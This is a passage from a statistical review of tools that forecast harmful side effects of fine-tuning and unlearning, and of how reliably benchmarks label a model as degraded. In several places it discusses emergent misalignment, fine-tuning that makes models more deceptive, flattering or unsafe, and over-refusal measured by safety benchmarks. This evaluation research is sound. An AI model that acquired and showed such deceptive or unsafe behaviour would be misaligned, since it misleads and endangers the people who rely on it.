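where coverage is the share of harmful changes for which the crosscoder has a feature. For emergent misalignment the reported recall is 68.2 percent. If the coverage was complete, that is also the true recall, but at a coverage of one half the true recall would be 34 percent. Kassem and colleagues don't estimate the coverage. They do acknowledge that general text is of limited use for interpreting "nuanced or rare capabilities", and a developer is especially likely to overlook those without a tool.

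The answer key may also list harmful effects that the model never showed, because Gemini could match a feature to one of the test's prompts instead of to something the model wrote. For example, a feature about bombs could be listed because a prompt mentioned a bomb, even if the model's answer was harmless. According to Kassem and colleagues, the model they trained on insecure code gave harmful or toxic answers to only about 4.7 percent of the prompts.

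The researchers most likely scored only the features on the harmful list, which would also explain why there are no unaffected cases. Training a model on insecure code must have strengthened programming features, most of which have no connection with toxic or deceptive answers. If each of these had counted as a false alarm, MNEME could hardly have had a precision of 100 percent. Every feature on the harmful list is a positive case by definition, so any method scored on that list alone, even random guessing, would get perfect precision.

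### What the MNEME results still support

On the Alpaca model, GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent and MNEME scored 92.9. The 1.2-point gap is too small to prove that GPT-4o is better, but MNEME needed 200 million tokens of text and the weights of two models to do about as well. Kassem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o inferred that ordinary instruction training can erase a model's safety behaviour. That is general knowledge about fine-tuning, which GPT-4o could apply without examining either model.

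MNEME did much better than GPT-4o elsewhere, scoring 68.2 percent to 27.9 percent on emergent misalignment and 82.2 percent to 37.1 percent on the ten-example model. This is the best evidence in the paper that looking inside a model can reveal something a well-informed guess would miss. The evidence is still weak, because these test sets contain no unaffected cases, so the gap only shows that MNEME flagged more cases. GPT-4o might have closed the gap if asked to flag anything remotely plausible.

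The unlearning results are sounder because the MMLU labels don't depend on MNEME. These results support the claim that MNEME finds most of the subjects whose scores fall, but the number of false alarms is unknown. Finding most of those subjects could be enough for a first screening if the list of flagged subjects is short enough to be worth checking.

Kassem and colleagues also made two observations that don't require subject-level benchmark labels. As they increased the strength of the unlearning, the features' decoder rows became shorter overall, which is expected if unlearning suppresses features and the crosscoder detects this. They also ran the fine-tuning data through the crosscoder and compared the most strongly activated features with those MNEME had identified. For 40 percent of the features, the meanings overlapped by more than 90 percent. However, the comparison used Llama-3.1-70B,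 which had also generated the feature descriptions.

Changing the features and measuring the side effects would give stronger evidence. In an abstract for the ICML machine learning conference, Kassem and colleagues wrote that retraining on texts that strongly activate the features could partly reverse the side effects. That result would have linked the features to the damage much more directly. Kassem and colleagues do not repeat the claim in the published paper, where they describe their evidence as correlational.

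### Forecasts that miss the size or the direction

Wang and colleagues avoid one of these problems, because the labels for Manipulating Data Features come from real fine-tuning. Their main results are for Qwen3-14B, trained on data from a model that was told to love a particular target. The table gives the percentage of answers that name the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
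|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close to the actual results. The preference for Reagan was forecast to rise by 12.6 points but rose by 89. The preference for New York City was forecast to rise modestly but almost disappeared.

Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that the method "reliably captures the direction and magnitude" of the change, or their description of it as "reliable prediction" in an abstract for the ICLR conference. On average, the four forecasts are 40.5 points away from the real result, while predicting no change would have been off by 46 points. The forecast rises for pandas and Reagan are almost identical, at 12.4 and 12.6 points, so a developer would have had no reason to worry more about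 the Reagan data, even though it produced a model that named Reagan nearly every time.

The results on other models are similar. In Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2 percent and the real rate after fine-tuning was 63.4.

The method also can't account for the amount of training data, because it averages over the examples. For Reagan, with α at 2, it forecast 17.6 percent whether the researchers averaged over 4 examples or 256. They present this as an advantage, since the method needs only a few examples. But actual training on 4 examples would hardly have the same effect as training on the full set of 8,747, though the average is much the same for both. Wang and colleagues add that every example in these datasets carried the bias, and they expect mixtures of biased and ordinary data to be harder.

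### Why New York City went wrong

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on normal data, which came from a model without the special instructions. New York City's rate fell from 75.8 to 0.8 percent, slightly lower than the 3.4 percent it reached with the biased data. The fall therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general and to have little to do with a hidden preference for the city. The forecast of a rise was very wrong about how the rate would change from the original model, but arguably right about the effect of the bias compared with normal data.

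The scoring rule may have contributed to the fall. An answer counts as a preference for New York City if it mentions the city, and for Qwen3-14B the researchers also counted mentions in the model's reasoning before the answer. If the reasoning mentioned New York, Paris and Kyoto and the answer was Kyoto, the response would still count as a preference for New York. Some of the fine-tuning examples have very short outputs, such as "14". If training on them made the model's reasoning shorter, it would mention fewer cities, and its rate would fall even if its preference stayed the same. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation and leave the cause of the fall to future work.

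The forecast for the normal data is zero for all four targets. A zero means that the forecast shift was below the researchers' threshold, so the method found nothing. For New York City, it missed a change of 75 points, but the forecast looks almost perfect in the table because the real rate was 0.8 percent.

### How the researchers chose the strength

Wang and colleagues explain in their appendix that the "best" α, which sets how strongly the average is added, was the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently.

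The paper's own figures support the view that its forecasts were not fitted to the measured results. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data that includes safety topics, the model gave unsafe answers 41.85 percent of the time. The forecast was 43.25 percent with α at 1 and 47.25 percent with α at 2, and the paper reported the second, although the first was closer. It did the same for instruction data without safety topics. Choosing α to fit the measured rates would have produced closer forecasts in both cases.

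However, the rule makes it hard for the method to forecast a decrease. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as "maximizing the expression of latent behavioral traits" while keeping the text coherent. If they choose the strength, from α = 0 upwards, that brings out the most of a behaviour, the forecast can never be lower than the model's original rate, which is the forecast at α = 0. None of their reported forecasts is lower, apart from the zeros that stand for no finding. The method as they used it could therefore hardly have forecast the fall in New York City's rate, whatever the data contained.

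### Safety forecasts

In the safety tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four datasets and measured the percentage of attack prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 |
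| Insecure code | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 |

All four rates rose, as forecast, but anyone who believed that fine-tuning generally makes models a little less safe would have predicted this too. The forecasts are less useful for choosing between datasets. They were higher for both instruction sets than for either code set, but training on code turned out to be worse.

Secure code also made the model less safe than insecure code did, which is odd because researchers use this kind of insecure code to produce emergent misalignment and the secure code as a harmless comparison. The gap of 2.45 points may be noise, as the test has only 200 prompts. The test may also measure something other than emergent misalignment. Its prompts try to trick a model into dropping its refusals, and Kassem and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment differs from this kind of jailbreaking, since it appears when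 a model gives harmful answers to questions that nobody designed as attacks. If the test does miss emergent misalignment, the criterion is deficient, and a tool that correctly forecast the rise in emergent misalignment would get no credit for it.

Wang and colleagues also tried negative values of α, which subtract the average of the training data instead of adding it. If adding the average imitates training on the data, subtracting it should push the behaviour the other way. For Reagan, the rate goes up when they add the average and down when they subtract it, as expected. But for the instruction data with safety topics, adding the average at a strength of 2 raises unsafe answers from 40.75 to 47.25 percent, and subtracting it at the same strength raises them to 48.00 percent. Since both changes make the model less safe, the forecast rise is poor evidence about the effect of this dataset.

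### A test with plenty of unaffected cases

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids several of these problems. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks for the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Six of the datasets are harmless questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and music theory.

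To get the labels, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour, with one bad option per question. A case counts as affected only if the rise in bad choices is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Under the second condition, a change that any fine-tuning would have caused, like the one in New York City's rate, would not count as an effect of the particular dataset.

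Only about 22 percent of the cases in the final test are affected. Chen and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answered "no" would have an accuracy of about 78 percent, so they consider plain accuracy misleading and report three other measures:

- Balanced accuracy is accuracy on a version of the test in which half of the cases are affected. Always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.
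- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen affected case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing scores 0.5.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Always forecasting 22 percent would score about 0.17.

Leading language models scored close to chance when they were simply asked for a forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5 had 51.0 percent. GPT-4o, a much older model, had scored 94.1 percent in Kassem and colleagues' test on the Alpaca model. The two tasks differ in other ways, but a model that can't tell affected cases from unaffected ones can still score that high if the test set has no unaffected cases.

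Chen and colleagues' own forecaster did better. One language model inspects the training data and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second step turns the report into scores for how strongly the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with how often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already chose the bad options. The forecaster achieved a balanced accuracy of 69.7 percent, an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134 on models and datasets kept out of its training. These figures are better evidence of skill than MNEME's more impressive-looking 95 percent, because a forecaster that always raised the alarm would have done badly on this test.

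Reporting several measures also revealed a weakness that AUROC alone would not have shown. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well as their own forecaster, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were badly off, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of always forecasting 22 percent.

Many of the models in Chen and colleagues' test are proprietary, so they couldn't run the method from Wang and colleagues' Manipulating Data Features, which requires access to a model's activations. The closest substitute they could use was the target model's original rate of bad choices, which had an AUROC of 0.410 on its own. That rate doesn't depend on the training data, so the result is weak evidence about Wang and colleagues' method.

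The AUROC of 0.801 may also make the forecasts look more specific than they are. The statistical model relies almost entirely on the score for general misbehaviour, which is the same for all 16 kinds of misbehaviour on a given dataset. The forecaster may therefore be better at telling corrupting datasets from harmless ones than at predicting which misbehaviour a dataset will cause.

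## How reliable is a benchmark's verdict that a model got worse?

Chen and colleagues counted a case as affected only if the rise in bad answers was statistically significant. Kassem and colleagues describe no such test for MNEME's MMLU labels, and some of the drops they list are so small that they could easily be due to chance. Zephyr-7B's tenth-largest drop is in jurisprudence, where it went from 79 right answers out of 108 to 76 (73.15 to 70.37 percent). College physics and two computer science subjects, also among its ten largest drops, fell by three answers each. Llama-3-8B's much larger drop in professional medicine, from 203 right answers out of 272 to 70, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

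### How often chance takes away three answers

Even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors vary with the hardware, the software and the batch of requests being processed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same settings, and 1.3 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Using different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent.

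Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, changes more answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models. In a typical comparison on MMLU, one version was right and the other wrong on 14 percent of the questions.

Suppose an intervention changes 10 percent of the answers in a 100-question subject without making the model better or worse. Each question has a 5 percent chance of going from right to wrong and a 5 percent chance of going from wrong to right. The average net loss is zero, but its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.10), or about 3.2 questions, so a net loss of three or more happens about 21 percent of the time. If all 57 MMLU subjects were this size, about 12 would drop by at least three points by chance, and about four would drop by at least five. Even if only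 2 percent of answers changed, as in Kübler and colleagues' reruns, about two subjects would drop by at least three points by chance.

The real numbers would be lower because many MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions. But small drops matter a lot for MNEME. Its 98 percent recall on Zephyr would mean that most of the degraded subjects had drops no larger than the one in jurisprudence.

### Testing a single drop

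The right test for a drop compares the two models question by question. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. Questions with the same result both times say nothing about which model is better. If the intervention did no harm overall, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b losses by chance:

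p = P(at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

This is a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Researchers often treat the two scores as independent instead, which overestimates the noise because both models answered the same questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this makes the estimated uncertainty about 2.2 times too large when accuracy is near 50 percent and 10 percent of answers change.

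Kassem and colleagues list only accuracies, which give the difference between b and c but not their separate values. That difference is enough to show that some drops can't be statistically significant. For jurisprudence, the p-value is lowest if the model lost three answers and gained none, which gives 1/8, or 0.125. Seven losses and four gains would give 0.27. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which a net loss of three answers can't reach, either in jurisprudence or in the three other subjects with the same loss. Zephyr's college chemistry score fell from 49 to 45, and its p-value can't be lower than 1/16, or 0.0625. Half of Zephyr's ten largest drops therefore can't pass the test, whatever the individual answers were.

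Llama's six-answer drop in chemistry is borderline. It is significant at the 0.05 level if the model lost seven correct answers and gained one (p = 0.035), but not if it lost eight and gained two (p = 0.055). The evidence for Kassem and colleagues' main example of a side effect may therefore be weak. Llama's drop in professional medicine is significant under any combination of losses and gains, with a p-value below one in a trillion.

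The number of questions matters as much as the size of the percentage drop. Zephyr's score on moral scenarios fell by 3.7 points, slightly less than its chemistry score, but moral scenarios has 895 questions, so the model got 33 fewer right. If 14 percent of the answers changed, the p-value would be about 0.002.

The test accounts for randomness in the questions but not in the intervention, which might turn out differently if a developer repeated it. Singh compared two compression methods in eight settings and repeated each comparison with five random samples of the data used to tune the compression. In five of the eight settings, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. A label from one unlearning run may therefore be correct for that model but wrong for the unlearning method in general.

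### Testing 57 subjects at once

With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each of 57 subjects, a model that had not got worse at anything could still be labelled worse in about three. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.0009. Even with no gains, a subject would then need at least 11 losses to count as affected. Zephyr's moral scenarios, with the p-value of 0.002 estimated above, would not qualify. A milder alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the subjects labelled affected. It seems better suited to benchmark labels, where missing real damage also matters.

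Kübler and colleagues combine the evidence from several benchmarks in three ways. They pool all the changed answers, test whether the largest drop is bigger than chance would produce, or combine the separate p-values. These methods can detect small losses. In one compressed Llama model, accuracy across all the questions fell by only 0.79 points, yet the pooled p-value was about 0.00002. But a combined test only shows that the model got worse somewhere. A side-effect tool makes predictions about particular subjects, and the evidence for a loss in each one may be weak even when the combined evidence is very strong.

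### Setting the threshold beforehand

Statistical significance doesn't make a drop important, since a large enough test can detect a trivial one. A researcher also needs a threshold for how large a drop matters, and has to choose it before seeing the results. With a threshold of 2.9 points, for example, Zephyr's drop in college physics counts and its drop in jurisprudence doesn't. Zephyr gave three fewer correct answers in each subject, and the percentages differ only because physics has 102 questions and jurisprudence has 108. Anyone who knew which of the two a tool had flagged could pick a threshold that made the tool look right.

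Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found that none had stated an acceptable difference in advance. The choice of this margin also affected the results of his own audit. He first read his preregistered rules as allowing a different margin for each claim, and by that reading five claims had too few test questions. He later withdrew that reading and went back to a uniform margin of two points, which left one.

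The label "not affected" needs evidence too. Failing to find a significant drop may only mean that the test was too short. To show that a model is no more than m worse, a researcher needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

questions, where d is the share of questions on which the two versions differ. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly clearing a model at 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an unharmed model an 80 percent chance of passing. With d at 14 percent and m at two points, Singh gets 2,164 questions. He presents this as enough to rule out a change in either direction, but an 80 percent chance of doing that takes about 3,000. The smaller number is correct for ruling out a drop, which is what these labels require.

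No MMLU subject has 2,164 questions, and a subject with 100 can only rule out drops of more than about nine points. Many subjects should therefore get a third label, "undetermined", and be excluded from the tool's score. These subjects could easily be the majority. In Singh's collection, 69 percent of the older comparisons and 78 percent of the newer ones showed neither a clear difference nor equivalence within two points.

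### Why changes are noisier than levels

MMLU can be a good measure of what a model knows and still be a poor measure of how that knowledge has changed. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than noise. Let r_xx be the reliability of the subject scores before an intervention, r_yy their reliability afterwards, and r_xy the correlation between the two sets. If both sets vary by the same amount, the reliability of the changes is

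((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.85, the result is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33.

Changes in scores are less reliable than the scores themselves because subtraction removes most of the real differences and keeps the noise. For example, the scores before and after a change to the model might each have a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is real and 0.1 is noise. The two sets might have a correlation of 0.85, since most subjects that were easy for the model before are still easy afterwards. The variance of the score changes is then 2 − 2 × 0.85, or 0.3. Noise from the two sets accounts for 0.2 of that, so only a third of the variation in the score changes is real. Even a tool that predicted the real changes perfectly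 would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the measured ones.

This calculation assumes that the noise in the score before the change is unrelated to the noise in the score after it. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, point out that classical test theory usually makes this assumption and that it can be wrong. It is probably wrong for benchmarks, because both models answer the same questions. If a subject contains unusually hard questions, both scores fall and the effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If half of the noise were shared, the reliability in the example would rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

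Difference scores can still be reliable when the original scores are reliable and the real changes vary a lot, as David Trafimow showed in a 2015 paper that Mohiyeddini cites. Llama's unlearning probably meets the second condition, since even its ten largest drops range from 49 points in professional medicine to 6 in chemistry. Mild fine-tuning that shifts every subject by a point or two would not meet it. Even a perfect measure would then have a reliability near zero, as *Beyond classical metrics* explains, because the real changes would hardly differ from each other. Low reliability therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark is bad, but it does mean that the benchmark can't rank subjects by how much they were damaged.

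According to Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, professional standards for educational and psychological testing require testers to report the reliability of any difference they interpret and act on. For benchmark labels, a researcher could estimate this reliability by splitting each subject's questions into two halves and checking whether both halves show similar drops. The split would also expose regression to the mean. A list of the ten largest drops tends to include subjects where bad luck added to the real damage, so a fresh set of questions would probably show smaller drops.

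### Losses hidden behind a stable score

A score can also stay the same while many answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes "flips". They found compressed models that matched the originals in accuracy, because losses and gains cancelled out, but did significantly worse at writing free-form answers. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons show exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but some answers changed in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others. A benchmark label would mark this subject as unaffected, and McNemar's test would also detect no change.

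Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that averaging makes little sense for knowledge because learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they count losses and gains separately. When they compared models before and after training to follow instructions, the losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. An average over all these subjects could hide a side effect that matters to users.

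Guessing makes these counts harder to interpret. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest will score about 70 percent on every run, but between two runs 7.5 percent of the questions go from right to wrong, and as many go from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of lucky guesses before training multiplied by the share of wrong answers afterwards. Here that is 10 percent times 30 percent, or 3 points, so they would still report 4.5 percent of the questions as forgotten. The correction is too small because a question the model guessed at is more likely than average to be wrong the next time.

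Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as a sign of damage, since unchanged models produce them too. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B had flip rates of 8.7 and 9.0 percent, but only the second had clearly become less accurate. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on flips, but flips can still help find side effects, because a model has changed even if some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Running the original model several times would show how many flips to expect from noise alone.

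### Wrong answer keys

Adding questions reduces random noise but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain errors. The worst subject is virology, where Zephyr's score dropped most. Of the virology questions examined, 57 percent had some fault and 33 percent had the wrong answer in the key. Llama's ten largest drops include college chemistry, professional law and human aging, which are also among the seven subjects with the most errors.

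Errors in a benchmark's answer key make real losses look smaller. They would cancel out in the subtraction if they lowered both scores equally, but they lower the score more when the model knows the answers. Suppose a model knows every answer in a subject where a third of the key is wrong. It scores 67 percent. If unlearning then removes all of that knowledge, the model guesses and scores 25 percent, so the measured drop is 42 points. With a correct key, the drop would have been 75 points.

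Faulty answer keys can also exaggerate a loss. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that models that give the wrong answers listed in the key may have memorised them during training. An intervention that disrupts this memory lowers the score without removing any real knowledge.

Memorisation was one reason OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it released in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. In 59.4 percent of these tasks, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests reject working solutions for not using a function name that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or specific details of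 the description for some tasks.

The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of tasks were flawed. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If fine-tuning makes a model forget one of those function names, its score can fall even though it programs as well as before.

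Software that picks the answer out of a model's text can also introduce errors. In one of Singh's tests, changing the extraction rule raised a model's score for the same output from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Interventions can easily cause such errors because they often change how a model writes. Harmon and colleagues saw that models specialised in coding answered a factual question and then continued with code, which made the answer hard to extract.

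### Safety scores for incoherent models

Scoring is harder still for safety tests, which usually rely on an LLM judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, judged the answers. One training set was ARC, a multiple-choice science test with single-letter answers. Training on it raised the rate of supposedly harmful answers from 27 to 49 percent in Qwen-3-4B and from 7 to 36 percent in Qwen-3-8B.

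The researchers read the answers and found that models trained on such restricted formats often replied to safety questions in the same formats. A model might answer a dangerous request with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm. The fine-tuning had made the models bad at ordinary conversation, which is a serious side effect, but the benchmark recorded it as a loss of safety. A tool that correctly predicted a loss of coherence and no increase in harmful help would therefore be marked wrong.

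Even when a model's answers are coherent, the verdict can depend on the judge and the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge, which looks for compliance rather than harm, to score models trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics problems, it scored as safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

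Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety, so that incoherent text stands out. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends adding a second, independently trained judge that checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. Such a judge should be less likely to misjudge a one-letter reply.

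One answer per request may not be enough either. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, including on AI safety, while leading commercial models rarely did. A fine-tuned model may therefore give a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. Sampling several answers to each request would show how much of a change in the safety score comes from this inconsistency.

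## Do benchmarks measure what their names say?

Sampling several answers makes a score steadier, but the score may still depend on something other than what the benchmark is named after. Few benchmark designers check this carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, though some only suggested that its design captured users' intentions better. Only 35 percent compared the benchmark with others meant to measure something similar.

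### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues made such comparisons by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour). They had to do much of the sorting themselves, because benchmark papers describe their aims inconsistently.

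They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored so close to the median model that the ranking meant little. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether models answered in the expected format. In one of these, the prompt required a one-word reply, but 52 of the questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which shows whether two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Without ties, it is

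ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one benchmark and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on the other, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. If the names are accurate, two refusal benchmarks should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with a reasoning benchmark.

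A second analysis used the answers to individual questions. It assumes that model m answers question i correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. If separate abilities hardly improve the AUROC, one ability is enough to describe both benchmarks.

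### Safety names and capability names

The average correlation between benchmarks for the same capability was 0.29 higher than between benchmarks for the same safety concept. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had near-zero or negative correlations. Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Using separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.012 for pairs within a capability concept and by 0.032 for pairs within a safety concept.

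With summarisation excluded, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks for the same capability. Fitting separate abilities for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark improved the AUROC by 0.011, less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning benchmarks. These results therefore give no reason to think that "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks measure different things.

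Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) are much easier to tell apart. Their average correlation was −0.42, and modelling them as separate abilities improved the AUROC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. But a single trait, general readiness to refuse, could produce both results by raising one score and lowering the other. The single-ability formula can't represent scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and how often they refused harmless borderline questions. If fine-tuning makes a model less ready to refuse in general, benchmarks could label that one change as both worse refusal and better over-refusal.

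The main results don't depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, the gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

### General ability and model size

Capability benchmarks correlate strongly with one another partly because some models are better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general ability from their correlations, which they list as a limitation.

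Some safety benchmarks also track general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted combination on which models differed most. Among chat models, this score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the benchmarks. It correlated at 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues treat as alignment benchmarks. Both measure how much people or LLM judges like a model's answers. A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the combined score at about √0.71, or 0.84, so MT-Bench follows general ability nearly as closely as a capability benchmark does. Desai and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. On average, these correlated only 0.04 more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks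 for other safety concepts.

Kearns suspected that general ability is largely a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and controlling for size lowered it to 0.48. In a standard factor analysis, which is used to identify a few hidden abilities behind many scores, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. When Kearns added model size and allowed for an S-shaped relation between ability and scores, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent, so neither dominated. But the S-shaped relation without model size gave nearly the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so we can't conclude that the original dominant factor was only size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also suggests that models of the same size differ in something general, perhaps the quality of their training.

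### Does the scoring format explain the agreement?

Two benchmarks can also correlate because they score answers in the same way. Desai and colleagues tested this on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With two formats (LLM judge and everything else), it was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

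The second result is hard to interpret, though it looks like a very large method effect. All the benchmarks with an LLM judge in this comparison are refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, doesn't use a judge. The regression therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of sharing a judge from the effect of measuring refusal. The result held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another model, so a quirk of one judge doesn't explain it, but this overlap still might. The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench is more informative. It ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks, as we would expect if format affected the rankings, but it is only one case.

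The bias benchmarks provide clearer evidence. Several report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same group from different benchmarks.

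### A bias benchmark that follows reasoning

A model's score on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, can depend on how well it reasons as well as how biased it is. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong from "Maria", "John" and "not answerable". The correct choice is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model may choose John because it assumes men are stronger, or just because it reasons badly.

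Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score belongs with reasoning by calculating

R = (average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks) − (average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks)

R uses the absolute values of the correlations, so it ignores whether they are positive or negative. For BBQ accuracy, R was 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like the other benchmarks in its group. For OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, R was −0.52 or lower for all three capabilities tested, which places it firmly in its own group.

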